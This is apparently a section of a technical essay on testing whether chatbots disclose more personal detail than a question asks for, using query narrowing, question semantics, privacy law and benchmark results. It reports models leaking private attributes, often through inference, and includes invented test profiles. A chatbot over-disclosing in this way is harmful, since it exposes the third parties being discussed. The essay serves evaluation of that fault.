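Database theory formalizes the idea of a narrower query as query containment. One query is contained in another if every record it returns is also returned by the other, whatever data the database holds. Because this must be true for any data, a tester can't rely on coincidence. If all the Hamburg staff currently work in purchasing, a list of Hamburg staff is part of the list of purchasing staff, but hiring someone in Hamburg for another department would change that.

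Under this definition the sick-leave question is narrower, since everyone it picks out works in purchasing. Containment compares only the records returned and ignores what a reader learns from the fact that a record met the condition. This omission is harmless when testers filter YouTube videos by distance, but when the records describe people, the condition is often itself a personal detail.

A better definition, from the logic of questions, is that a wider question entails a narrower one. *Partitioning Logical Space* (Groenendijk and Stokhof, 1990) defines one question as entailing another if every true and complete answer to the first also answers the second. In its example, "Who walks in the garden?" entails "Does Mary walk in the garden?", because a full list of the walkers settles whether Mary is one of them.

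In their theory, a question divides all possible situations into groups, with one group for each complete answer. Suppose Maria Keller is either head of purchasing or a buyer, and works in either Hamburg or Munich. There are four possible situations:

| | Hamburg | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Head of purchasing | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
| Buyer | Situation 3 | Situation 4 |

The question "What are Keller's job title and office?" has a different answer in each of the four situations, so each situation forms its own group. "What is Keller's job title?" has one answer in situations 1 and 2 and another in 3 and 4, so the groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Each group for the first question lies inside a group for the second, so the first question entails the second.

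The sick-leave question fails this test because a complete list of purchasing staff does not show which of them are on sick leave. It would be narrower only if the source query had asked both who works in purchasing and which of them are on sick leave.

In a narrowing test, a follow-up query q′ is narrower than a source query q if q entails q′ but q′ does not entail q. There are four common ways to build such a pair.

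| What the narrowing reduces | Source query | Follow-up query | What it cuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | What are Keller's and Brandt's job titles? | What is Keller's job title? | Brandt's job title |
| Attributes | What are Keller's job title and office? | What is Keller's job title? | Keller's office |
| Dates | Where has Keller worked since 2005? | Where has Keller worked since 2015? | Employers she left before 2015 |
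| Granularity | What is Keller's date of birth? | In what year was Keller born? | The day and month |

The tester also needs to know each question's scope, the set of personal details it calls for. Groenendijk (1999) gives a rule for this in *The Logic of Interrogation*, which models conversation as a game between an interrogator and a witness. The witness's statements must "exclusively address the issues raised". A statement meets this requirement if it rules out whole groups of situations, never part of a group.

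After the question about Keller's job title, the statement "She is head of purchasing" rules out situations 3 and 4, which form a whole group. "She is head of purchasing in Hamburg" also rules out situation 2 but keeps situation 1, so it splits a group and says too much. Groenendijk gives an equivalent test that is easier to apply. A statement is permitted if a complete answer to the question would settle whether it is true. The same test therefore determines whether a detail is within a question's scope.

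This rule treats denials and assertions alike. A request for Keller's job title doesn't call for a statement that she is on sick leave, or for a statement that she isn't. The rule also gives a narrower question a smaller scope, because if a complete answer to q settles q′, it also settles every detail that q′ calls for.

The theory works well only when it is clear what a complete answer would contain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, this is often clear, but theorists disagree about what counts as an answer. "Tell me about Maria Keller" has no obvious complete answer, so its scope is undefined. A tester should instead name the topics, such as her career and education.

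"How can I reach Keller?" raises a different problem because it covers more than the user may need. A complete answer would list her work email, her mobile number and perhaps her home address, although any one of them might be enough. A chatbot that gave all three would still pass the test. Asking only for her work email avoids this.

Inquisitive semantics, a newer theory that the encyclopedia describes, handles some kinds of question better but is less useful here. Under this theory, any response that settles a question is an answer, even if it adds other information. "She is head of purchasing, and her mobile number is 555-0142" would therefore count as an answer. A tester needs Groenendijk's stricter rule to detect the extra detail.

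### Keeping the recipient and the purpose the same

The same question can call for different details depending on who is asking and why. The theory of contextual integrity explains why a tester should hold both constant. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) proposed that privacy means information flows according to the norms of its social context, such as medicine or the workplace. A patient can share a diagnosis with a doctor without losing privacy, but the doctor would normally violate the patient's privacy by sending it to their employer.

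*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow of information by five parameters. In the staff directory example, the sender is the company's chatbot, the recipient is the colleague who asked, the subject is Keller and the type of information is a mobile number. The fifth parameter, the transmission principle, is the condition under which the information passes, such as the subject's consent or the recipient's entitlement to it.

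A narrowing test should change the question only by asking about fewer people or by asking for fewer or coarser details. If the tester also switches from a colleague's account to a supplier's, the answer may be shorter because the supplier has weaker access rights rather than because the question is narrower.

Purpose is not one of the five parameters, although Nissenbaum reports being increasingly persuaded that the list should include how the recipient will use the information. Purpose matters here because it affects which details the recipient needs. An assistant booking Keller's flight may need her date of birth, while one booking her a restaurant table may need to know about an allergy. The restaurant booking is a smaller task, but neither set of details contains the other, so a tester who replaced the first purpose with the second would change the question without narrowing it.

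Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, make a similar point about messages that AI systems draft for their users. A detail that is appropriate to share with a close friend may be risky to share with a manager and unnecessary in a conversation about housing. On this view, a good message reveals as little private information as its goal allows, so the right amount depends on the goal.

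The context is harder to determine for a chatbot than it was for older software. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) observe in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that developers used to build each system for a particular application, so its context was fixed, whereas one chatbot now handles grammar, medicine and law. They discuss the private information that users type in, but the same difficulty affects the chatbot's answers. A tester can reduce it by using one account, giving the same background in both questions and starting a new conversation for each, so that the first answer doesn't become part of the context for the second.

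### From two premises to the exclusion relation

Let S(q) be the scope of a question q, and D(q) the set of personal details that the chatbot discloses in its answer. The argument for a narrowing test has two premises:

1. S(q′) ⊆ S(q)
2. D(q) ⊆ S(q) and D(q′) ⊆ S(q′)

Premise 1 is that the follow-up query q′ requires no information that the source query q does not. The tester guarantees this by choosing a pair in which q entails q′. Premise 2 is that each answer stays within the scope of its question. This is a standard of good behaviour, which a chatbot breaks when it over-discloses.

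It is tempting to conclude that the narrower answer must contain only details from the wider one:

D(q′) ⊆ D(q)

The subset relation does not follow, because Premise 2 limits what an answer may contain but does not require the answer to be complete. An answer to a broad question normally includes only some of the relevant details. A short biography may leave out most of a person's past employers, while a question about employment rightly returns the whole list. The narrower question then returns details that the broader one did not, though both answers are good. Groenendijk's rule also permits partial answers and forbids only excessive ones.

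The subset relation would follow from one more premise, D(q) = S(q), meaning that the wide answer is complete:

D(q′) ⊆ S(q′) ⊆ S(q) = D(q)

A search API nearly satisfies this extra premise, except when it shortens a large set of results. Chatbots routinely shorten their answers, so the premise will usually be false for them.

The two premises do support a different conclusion. Let C be the set of details that the narrowing cut out:

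C = S(q) \ S(q′)

Here the backslash means "without the members of". Everything in C lies outside the scope of the follow-up query, and by premise 2 everything in the follow-up answer lies inside it. The two sets therefore have no members in common:

D(q′) ∩ C = ∅

This is the exclusion relation applied to personal details instead of API fields. If the tester has judged the scopes correctly, a violation means the follow-up answer contains at least one detail outside the scope of its question.

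The wide answer, D(q), does not appear in the relation, so a tester could check the follow-up answer alone, as with JSON:API. The source query is still useful because it gives the tester a definite list of details to look for, so they don't have to decide in advance about everything a chatbot might say.

The wide answer also helps in interpreting a pass, which is informative only if the chatbot gives some of the excluded details when a question calls for them. If the chatbot doesn't mention Keller's degree even when asked about her education, the degree's absence from the follow-up answer proves little, because the chatbot may not have the information.

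### Three checks on one invented profile

Suppose a tester invents a Maria Keller whose record contains her current post, three former employers, an economics degree, a date of birth, a home address and a mobile number. The former employers are a shipping firm, a food wholesaler and a toolmaker. The source query is "Write a short profile of Maria Keller, covering her career and education", and its scope is

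S(q) = {post, shipping firm, wholesaler, toolmaker, degree}

The chatbot replies that Keller is head of purchasing, studied economics and began her career at a shipping firm. This is a reasonable short profile, and it discloses three details:

D(q) = {post, degree, shipping firm}

The follow-up query asks which companies Keller worked for before her present one. Its scope contains only the three former employers, so the narrowing has cut out her post and her degree:

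C = {post, degree}

The table applies three checks to five possible follow-up answers. The last and simplest check is that the follow-up answer should contain fewer details than the profile did.

| Details in the follow-up answer | Excess details | Subset relation | Exclusion relation | Fewer than three details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping firm, wholesaler, toolmaker | None | Fails | Holds | Fails |
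| Shipping firm, degree | Degree | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Post, degree, shipping firm | Post, degree | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Shipping firm, home address | Home address | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| None, because the chatbot refuses | None | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The best answer lists all three employers and nothing else, but the subset relation and the count both flag it as a fault. When the chatbot names one employer and adds the degree, both checks miss the excess. The subset relation also misses a chatbot that repeats its whole profile whatever the question, just as it missed an API that ignored the narrowing. The exclusion relation is correct in all of these cases.

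This check misses the home address. The source query did not ask for the address, so narrowing the query could not remove it, and it is therefore not in C. The subset relation flags the address only because this profile happened to omit it. If the chatbot had included the address in both answers, all three checks would have missed it.

The reason becomes clear when the excess in the follow-up answer is split into two parts:

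D(q′) \ S(q′) = (D(q′) ∩ C) ∪ (D(q′) \ S(q))

The exclusion relation detects all of the first part, which is excess that the source query had asked for, but none of the second, which is excess that neither query asked for. The tester can shrink the second part by also asking for the home address in the source query. The address then belongs to C, and the answer in the fourth row violates the relation.

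When the record is invented, the source query can ask for every field, so the test misses only excess details that the chatbot infers or makes up. This works even if the chatbot refuses to give the address when asked for it directly, because the relation doesn't depend on the answer to the wider query. A chatbot that withheld an address on request but volunteered it when asked about employers would have an obvious fault.

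A refusal passes every check, so the tester should also confirm that the follow-up answer contains what the user asked for. Otherwise, a chatbot that answers nothing would appear safest.

### When a good answer breaks the rule

A violation is evidence of over-disclosure only if a good answer would have stayed within the scope, and in some ordinary situations a good answer goes beyond it. Suppose the company employs two people called Maria Keller, and a colleague asks for Maria Keller's job title. A helpful chatbot replies that the Maria Keller in Hamburg is head of purchasing and the one in Munich is a lawyer. If the source query had asked for job title and office, both offices would count as excess under the exclusion relation, although the colleague needs them to tell the two women apart.

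A tester can avoid this false alarm by giving every invented person a unique name, or by writing "Maria Keller in Hamburg" in both questions. In the second case, the chatbot discloses nothing by repeating the office, because the user supplied it. Outside a controlled test, a reviewer would have to judge whether the extra detail was a sensible way to identify someone, as an office is but a home address rarely would be.

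A correct answer to the narrower question can still partly reveal the detail that the tester excluded. Suppose the source query asks for Keller's date of birth and the follow-up asks only for her age. If the chatbot answers on 1 July 2026 that she is 41, she must have been born between 2 July 1984 and 1 July 1985. If this counted as disclosure, every correct answer would fail, so the tester must define the excluded detail as the exact date.

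A colleague who knows that Keller's birthday is 14 March can still work out from her age that she was born on 14 March 1985. The chatbot has not over-disclosed, because the colleague asked for her age. Groenendijk and Stokhof distinguish what a statement settles by itself from what it settles for a hearer who already has other information. How a tester should count details that a reader can infer is part of the wider problem of identifying details in free text.

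Warnings are a more serious exception. Suppose a carer asks which medicines an elderly man takes, and in a separate conversation asks only whether there is ibuprofen in his cupboard. The chatbot says there is, but adds that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and that taking the two together can cause dangerous bleeding. Under the metamorphic relation, mentioning warfarin counts as a fault because the narrower question didn't ask about his other medicines, but leaving out the warning could lead to him being injured.

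The scope therefore can't depend on the literal wording alone when a question's purpose is clear and someone's safety is at stake. The chatbot could have disclosed less by telling the carer to check with a pharmacist before giving him the ibuprofen, but a carer might ignore such a vague warning. No general rule settles how much detail a warning needs. Testers can leave hazards out of the records they use for narrowing tests and examine warnings separately.

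Groenendijk raises another problem with the strict rule. It forbids answering "Did someone rescue Bea?" with "Alf rescued Bea", because that reply goes beyond yes or no. Groenendijk thinks the witness deserves praise for anticipating the obvious next question. A workplace equivalent would be asking whether Keller has a deputy and hearing "Yes, Tom Brandt".

However, a harmful disclosure can have the same form. Suppose a colleague asks whether Keller is in the office today, and the chatbot replies that she is at home recovering from surgery. This reply also anticipates an obvious next question, why she is away. Groenendijk's game has only an interrogator and a witness, so it leaves out the interests of the person they are discussing. A tester should either avoid follow-up queries that call for a yes or no, or have a person review the violations those queries produce.

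### Reasons to give no more than the question calls for

Premise 2 is a norm, so logic alone cannot justify it. The most general support comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people normally treat conversation as a cooperative activity governed by a few maxims. The maxims of quantity are to be as informative as the exchange requires and to "not make your contribution more informative than is required." Grice compares this with mending a car, where a mechanic who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

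Groenendijk offers some evidence that people follow such a norm. Speakers who go beyond the question tend to mark the extra information with words such as "actually" or "in fact", which they would not need to do if listeners expected unlimited detail. The evidence is a linguist's judgments about a handful of sentences, so it is suggestive at best.

Grice had doubts about the maxim against saying too much, because excess information might merely waste time and the maxim "Be relevant" might already rule it out. But he also noted that excess information can mislead, because listeners assume the speaker has a reason for including it. For example, a colleague who asks for Keller's job title and also receives her mobile number may conclude that she welcomes calls. The maxim saves the listener time and confusion but does not protect Keller.

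Privacy law adds that protection but ties it to the purpose of the processing, not the user's question. Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for that purpose. The duty falls on the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A user's question may be good evidence of the purpose but doesn't define it. A company could argue that its directory exists to help staff contact each other, and that a mobile number serves this purpose in any answer.

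In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) has a similar rule for medical information. In *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, the Department of Health and Human Services traces the rule to existing confidentiality codes and practices. As reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the rule requires healthcare organisations covered by the law to "make reasonable efforts" to limit the information they use, disclose or request to the minimum necessary for the intended purpose. They cannot send a patient's whole record unless they can justify all of it as reasonably needed.

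The exemptions show where lawmakers thought such a limit would be inappropriate. A list from Ohio State University includes disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment, disclosures that the law requires, and disclosures to the person the information is about. The treatment exemption fits the warfarin example, since a doctor may need a fact that nobody thought to ask about. Under the exemption for individuals, a hospital chatbot could tell patients more about their own health than they asked for without breaking the minimum-necessary rule.

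Some developers apply the same principle where the law does not require it. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a program that stands between an AI agent and a person's fitness tracker data. The authors note that HIPAA mostly does not cover such data, but they borrow its standard anyway. In their example, answering a question about last night's sleep does not require six weeks of heart rate, workout and body weight data. The program can release information at four levels of detail, from a simple flag to the raw data, and it uses the least detailed level that answers the question within the user's permissions.

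Contextual integrity supports the norm only conditionally. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that privacy means minimising data, and considers sharing personal information acceptable as long as the flow is appropriate. If everyone in Keller's company expects mobile numbers to circulate freely, an answer that includes hers may be over-informative without violating her privacy. The sick-leave answer is different, because in most workplaces information about a colleague's health is not meant to circulate freely.

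An exclusion violation therefore shows that a chatbot gave a detail the question did not call for. The relation doesn't measure the norms of the setting, which determine whether giving the detail also infringed someone's privacy. Testers can use the five parameters to decide which violations are serious.

### Users who are entitled to more

A critic might object that a user who is entitled to the wide answer loses nothing by receiving it. For example, any employee may look up Keller's number in the directory. If the chatbot gives the number along with her job title, the employee learns nothing that was off limits and may save some time.

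The objection is strongest when people ask about themselves. Someone who asks a health app how many steps they took yesterday, and is also told their resting heart rate, loses a few seconds at most. HIPAA likewise exempts disclosures to the individual from its minimum necessary standard. So a narrowing test on users' questions about themselves measures relevance more than privacy.

When a user asks about someone else, that person is usually the one disclosure could harm. Keller has an interest in how many people have her number, even if each of them could have found it. Most colleagues never look it up, because doing so takes a reason and a little effort. A chatbot that adds the number to every answer about her removes the need for either.

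Entitlement also tends to depend on the purpose. A hospital clerk may have access to a patient's record to send bills, but the minimum-necessary rule still limits which parts of it the clerk should use. Nissenbaum treats entitlement as one of many possible transmission principles, so a recipient's entitlement to some information specifies only one of the five parameters.

Answers can also reach people other than the person who asked. The colleague may paste the chatbot's reply into an email to a supplier, or ask the question while sharing a screen in a meeting. The supplier is not entitled to Keller's number, and the colleague may not notice that the reply includes it. A reply with only her job title would have been safe to forward.

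Kodathala and colleagues make the related point that once an application sends data to an AI model, the company that runs the model also holds that data, outside the user's control, regardless of what the user was entitled to see. This is a good reason to limit what reaches the model, but a shorter answer would not remove data the model has already received.

The critic could still say that answers with fewer personal details are less useful. Xiao and colleagues found some evidence for this when they had seven language models draft replies in 792 invented scenarios. Replies that left out sensitive details were 86.6% as useful as unrestricted replies, as rated by another model. However, the recipient's message in those scenarios pressed the user to explain, and the recipient often wanted the omitted details, so the result doesn't show that people miss details they never asked for.

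The objection therefore limits what a tester can infer from a violation, especially when users ask about themselves, but the test is still useful. To test privacy, a tester should use an account with ordinary access rights, ask about a third person, and include details that the account may see but that the follow-up question gives no reason to mention.

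## Identifying the personal details in a free-text answer

To check the exclusion relation, a tester must know which personal details an answer contains. An API's response lists its fields by name, but a chatbot can word the same detail in many ways. If it writes that Keller looks after everything the company buys, a search for "head of purchasing" finds nothing, although the answer has disclosed her job.

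### From prose to a set of details

It takes five steps to turn an answer into a set that a tester can compare:

1. Find the statements about the person.
2. Assign each statement to an attribute, such as job title or date of birth.
3. Merge statements that give the same detail in different words.
4. Record how finely the answer states each detail.
5. Decide whether details that a reader can only infer should count.

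An answer about Keller may also mention other people, offer advice or describe things that never happened. For example, "If Keller were on sick leave, Brandt would approve the order" discloses nothing about her health. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invented texts for testing software that detects personal information, labels each mention of such information as a real disclosure or a hypothetical one. Two people who checked 510 mentions agreed with 99.7% of these labels, so readers seem to find the distinction easy.

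A common way to find the statements in an answer is to have a language model rewrite it as single claims. "Keller, an economist by training, joined from a toolmaker in 2019" becomes three claims, about her education, a former employer and a date. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 such claims from 15 answers. Only one misstated its answer, but 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

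When extraction goes wrong, the model has often added something that wasn't in the answer. The most common errors in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) were claims that relied on outside knowledge or an invalid inference. Outside knowledge is a particular risk with real people, such as politicians, because the extracting model may add facts from its training data that the chatbot never mentioned. Using invented people avoids this risk because the training data contains no facts about them.

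A phone number is easy to assign to an attribute, but a clause that gives several details is harder. The extraction prompt in *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) calls for one best category per disclosure, from a list that includes occupation, family and health. If a chatbot writes that Keller took over purchasing after her maternity leave, a single category would cover either her job or the fact that she has a child, but not both. A narrowing test should let one statement count under several attributes, since the narrowing may have excluded only one of them.

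To merge paraphrases, the tester has to compare meanings. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) split records into single claims and had a model score how well another text supported each one, on a three-point scale from identical to unsupported. They asked the model five times per claim and kept the most common score. By this measure, 74% of the information in a set of medical notes was still exposed after a commercial tool had removed names and other identifiers.

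A tester who invented the record can skip much of this work by checking separately whether the answer discloses each excluded detail, such as Keller's degree.

### One sentence, three methods

Suppose Keller's record contains her job title, office, date of birth and mobile number. A colleague asks who approves orders, and the chatbot replies, "Maria Keller, who runs purchasing from Germany's largest port city, turned 40 in March 2025 and has a mobile number ending in 0142."

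String matching searches the answer for the exact values in the record. Named-entity recognition labels words as people, places, dates and so on, and detection tools usually combine it with fixed patterns for items such as phone numbers. A judge model is a language model instructed to report what the answer discloses. The table shows what each method would typically find.

| Value in the record | String matching | Entity recognition and patterns | Judge model |
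|---|---|---|---|
| Head of purchasing | Nothing | Nothing | Runs purchasing |
| Hamburg | Nothing | A place, Germany | Hamburg |
| 14 March 1985 | Nothing | A date, March 2025 | Born in March 1985 |
| 555-0142 | Nothing | Probably nothing, since the number is incomplete | The last four digits |

A list of synonyms would help string matching find the job title, but not the port city. Entity recognition can find a date, but it doesn't show that the date reveals when Keller was born. Only the judge can identify the city from the fact that Hamburg is Germany's largest port, or subtract 40 from 2025 to get a birth year.

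Vats and colleagues compared ways of finding personal details in 1,000 texts in 25 languages. Microsoft's Presidio, which combines pattern matching with entity recognition, found 23% of the details given in full but only 2% of those given in part, such as the last four digits of an identity number. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 78% and 84% of the partial details. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, such as religion and medical conditions, while the two language models found 74% and 77%.

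*CAPID* (2026) points out that Presidio covers fewer categories than such comparisons include, so part of the gap reflects what it was built to find. Language models have the opposite weakness of flagging too much. In *CAPID*'s own comparison, one earlier method based on a language model often flagged harmless fragments as personal. A judge therefore needs rules about what to leave out as well as the ability to recognise paraphrases.

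### Value hierarchies and a permitted ceiling

After recognising "Hamburg" in an answer, a judge must also check whether naming the city discloses more than the question asked for. If the colleague had asked which country Keller works in, "Germany" would be within the question's scope, but "Hamburg" would go beyond it.

To identify personal details in free-text answers, *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma, 2026) arranges the possible values of an attribute in a tree. Each value sits inside a coarser one, as a city sits inside a state. The benchmark has four such trees, with 323 values in total.

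| Attribute | Levels, from coarse to fine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | Continent, country, state, city | North America, United States, California, San Francisco |
| Age | Life phase, decade, exact age | Senior, seventies, 75 |
| Race and ethnicity | Heritage, ethnic group, ethnicity | Asian, Southeast Asian, Thai |
| Occupation | Sector, field, role cluster, job | Healthcare, nursing, specialized nursing, pediatric nurse |

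Number the levels from 1 at the coarsest. Let κ be the level of the private value in a person's profile, τ the finest level that the instructions permit (the ceiling), and d the finest level that the answer discloses, with d = 0 if it discloses nothing. The answer breaks the limit when

d > τ

If d = κ, the answer discloses the exact value. If τ < d < κ, it discloses something coarser than the private value but finer than permitted, which Fujita and colleagues call semantic leakage. For example, if the private value is San Francisco and the ceiling is country level, "from California" is semantic leakage.

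The same scale works in a narrowing test. If the source query asks for Keller's date of birth and the follow-up asks only for the year, the follow-up answer should be no more specific than the year. "Spring 1985" is too specific, even though it doesn't give the full date. The set of excluded details therefore has to contain every level finer than the year, or the test will miss answers that disclose only the season or month.

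*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) uses a simpler scale that needs no tree. A model labels each disclosure as the value itself, a range or only a cue. This suits attributes without a natural hierarchy, such as a medical condition, but a tester could not use it to distinguish a state-level limit from a country-level one.

### How often models exceeded the ceiling

Each of PDC-Bench's 16,105 samples combines an invented person's profile, a task such as writing a short introduction, and usually a limit on one attribute. Some samples forbid any mention of the attribute, others permit it down to a given level, and a control group has no limit. Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba each answered every sample once. The models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 but none of the strongest models of late 2026.

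Two judge models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5, then read the answers. Each judge received only the answer and the attribute, not the private value, the task or the limit, and returned the most specific value it could identify. A fixed program then located that value in the tree and compared its level with the limit. For example, the program placed "Bay Area" at California because the area includes cities other than San Francisco.

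| Result | GPT-4o as judge | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that broke the ceiling | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Violations coarser than the private value | 62% | 54% |
| Violations that exact matching missed | 81.5% | 84.7% |
| Violations that looser word matching missed | 54.0% | 59.8% |

By GPT-4o's count, Llama-3.1-70B exceeded the ceiling least often, in 6.5% of its answers, and GPT-4o-mini most often, in 13.2%. The violation rate varied far more by task than by model. When the instructions forbade any mention of a person's occupation, the rate was 0.2% for recommending productivity habits and 68.7% for describing the person's professional background. In the second task, the user asks for the information that the instructions forbid, and the models mostly gave it. A narrowing test avoids this conflict because its follow-up query no longer asks for the excluded detail. PDC-Bench's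 overall violation rate is therefore a poor predictor of what such a test would find.

How the models broke the limit is more useful to a tester. In 82% of violations, the detail could only be inferred from other facts in the answer. For example, a model told not to mention the occupation of a special-education teacher wrote that the person "specializes in designing and implementing individualized education programs." The 62% and the 82% measure different things because an answer can reveal the exact value without stating it, as these duties reveal the job.

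Readers had to infer 94% of the disclosed values for geography and age. Violations involving race and ethnicity were rare, but 87% of them gave the value word for word. String matching would therefore be adequate for ethnicity in this benchmark but almost useless for age.

### Whether inferable details count

These results depend on how much inference counts as disclosure. Fujita and colleagues had the judges report at three levels of certainty and calculated the violation rate at each level.

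| What counts as disclosed | Example | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the answer states or strictly implies | "The capital of Japan" discloses Tokyo | 1.9% |
| Also what follows from stated facts about the person | Medication-safety work discloses a pharmacy job | 10.0% |
| Also what is merely typical | A name or a hobby suggests a nationality | 19.9% |

The loosest rule gives a rate ten times as high as the strictest rule does on the same answers. Fujita and colleagues used the middle rule for their main results. It ranks the models almost exactly as the strictest rule does, but the loosest rule changes the order considerably.

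The middle rule is also the best choice for a narrowing test. The strict rule would pass the answer about the teacher, although any reader would know the job. The loosest rule would count guesses from a person's name, although the chatbot discloses nothing by repeating a name from the tester's question. The tester should still report stated and inferable details separately, so that readers who disagree about the inferable ones can look at the stated ones alone. Kaneko and colleagues make this possible by using one judge for statements of a value and another for remarks that narrow it down.

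Even the middle rule needs an exception for excluded details that any correct answer would reveal. If the narrowing cuts out Keller's age but keeps her career history, the dates of her jobs suggest that she is not in her twenties. To identify these details, the tester can write the shortest correct answer to the follow-up query and run the judge on it. Anything the judge finds there is unavoidable, and the tester should not count it against the chatbot.

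The rule also has to specify who is making the inference, since a colleague who knows Keller's birthday can infer more from an answer than a stranger can. The judge should assume an ordinary reader who has only the answer and general knowledge.

Some of the information an answer carries can't be found by reading it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that a model's routine answers can vary with private notes in its input even when the text never mentions them. A classifier trained on one model's answers was much better than chance at detecting whether a particular note was present, while a judge that read the text missed most cases. The experiment used a single user's profile, and the classifier detected the note's presence without recovering its full contents. A narrowing test based on reading answers will not catch this kind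 of leak, so a pass means only that the text discloses nothing to a reader.

### Why a stricter limit produces more violations

In the occupation samples, Fujita and colleagues tested the same profiles under different disclosure limits. The share of answers that broke the limit was 15.7% when the instructions permitted the role cluster, 24.6% when they permitted only the field, and 35.6% when they permitted only the sector. This shows that models comply less often with stricter limits, but it does not show that they disclose more under them.

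Identical answers would produce the same pattern. The table applies the three ceilings to four fixed descriptions of a pediatric nurse.

| Ceiling | "Works in healthcare" | "Works in nursing" | "Works in specialized nursing" | "Is a pediatric nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role cluster | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Violation |
| Field | Permitted | Permitted | Violation | Violation |
| Sector | Permitted | Violation | Violation | Violation |

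The number of violations rises from one to two to three as the limit gets stricter, although the answers have not changed. An answer that breaks a loose limit also breaks a stricter one, so the count can only stay the same or rise.

The instructions did have some effect on what the models wrote. On the same profiles in the benchmark, 30.8% of answers broke a complete ban on mentioning the occupation. If the models had given the same answers as under the sector limit, the rate would have been at least 35.6%, because the ban is stricter.

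Comparing the disclosed levels directly measures such an effect better. Fujita and colleagues paired each answer given under a limit with the same model's answer to the same task without one. In 51,122 pairs, the unrestricted answer was more specific than the limit allowed. Adding the limit brought 81.7% of these answers within the limit and made the answer more specific in only 143 cases.

Narrowing a question should have the same statistical effect. Asking for only the decade of birth, instead of the full date, excludes more possible answers than asking for only the year, so it will produce more violations even if the chatbot ignores the difference. To find out whether the chatbot discloses less, the tester should judge every answer against the same level of detail.

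### Details that the task did not need

PDC-Bench also has tasks that a model can complete without the private attribute, such as listing a person's technical skills when the attribute is age. Fujita and colleagues count any identifiable mention of the attribute in these answers as unnecessary exposure, even if it stays within the ceiling. Across all conditions, 26% of the answers exposed the attribute, and 38% did when the instructions set no limit. The figures from the second judge were 31% and 44%.

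The 38% is the benchmark's closest result to over-disclosure in ordinary use, because the model hasn't been told to withhold personal details and the task doesn't require them. But the figure covers very different tasks. Recommending general professional-development resources exposed ethnicity in 1.4% of answers, while summarizing a person's soft skills exposed their occupation in 85.4%. Some of this exposure comes from how the researchers classified the tasks, since it is hard to describe a teacher's communication skills without hinting at teaching.

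Slightly over half of the exposures revealed only a coarse detail, such as a country or a sector, and 23.6% revealed the full private value. Reporting only the 38% would give "works in education" the same weight as an exact age.

When the prompt allowed the model to include specific details "where relevant", the share of answers that exposed an unneeded attribute rose from 38% to 75%. A tester should therefore keep such wording the same in the source and follow-up queries. Otherwise, a difference that the tester attributes to the narrowing could come from the wording.

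Some tasks concerned decisions for which American law at least sometimes restricts the use of age or race. Models exposed the attribute in 36% of hiring recommendations and 35% of answers about loans. One hiring recommendation for a 75-year-old included the phrase "over five decades of professional practice". Recommendations normally mention experience, but an employer can infer the candidate's approximate age from this phrase. Across these tasks, 62% of the exposures implied the attribute in this way, so a search for ages and ethnic labels would have missed most of them.

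### How far judge models agree with people

Eight people labelled 400 of the answers, and their labels matched GPT-4o's on the level of disclosure in 86.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5's in 82.1%. These figures overstate how well the models grade disclosures, because they include the many answers that disclosed nothing. In a smaller set, people found a disclosure in 74 answers. GPT-4o chose the same level as people in only 67.6% of those and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.8%, though they were usually off by just one level.

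Violations are even harder to detect because they are rare. People labelled 289 answers that could have broken a limit and found 24 that did. Fujita and colleagues scored each method with F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are real violations with the share of real violations that the method flags.

| Method | F1, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Exact matching | 29.4 |
| Asking a model for the value, without detailed rules | 25.6 with GPT-4o, 31.4 with Claude Sonnet 5 |
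| The full procedure with rules and value trees | 57.1 with GPT-4o, 61.5 with Claude Sonnet 5 |

Replacing string matching with a language model brought no clear improvement by itself. The gain came from the detailed rules and the more careful mapping to the tree, although the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 24 real violations. The 95% interval for GPT-4o's improvement over the simple prompt runs from 13 to 50 points. The human labels used the same levels and similar rules, so comparing answers with them doesn't test whether the scheme is right.

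Any tester could borrow some of these rules. Advice to the person is not evidence about them, so recommending a conference in Munich doesn't place them there. Denials don't count, but a phrase such as "your patients" does, because it presupposes a medical job. The length of a career gives only a minimum age, although an example in the prompt contradicts this rule by inferring that a person is in their thirties from a degree and seven years of work. Fujita and colleagues note that this may have made the age results too fine-grained.

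Other studies report higher agreement on an easier task. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a judge given a list of protected attributes agreed with people on 95.5% of 157 attributes. *MuPPET* (2026) reports agreement of 94% to 96% on 103 samples. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), a judge was given the secret and asked whether a conversation had revealed it completely and explicitly. It matched a human reviewer in 93 of 100 conversations, and its errors included flagging partial disclosures.

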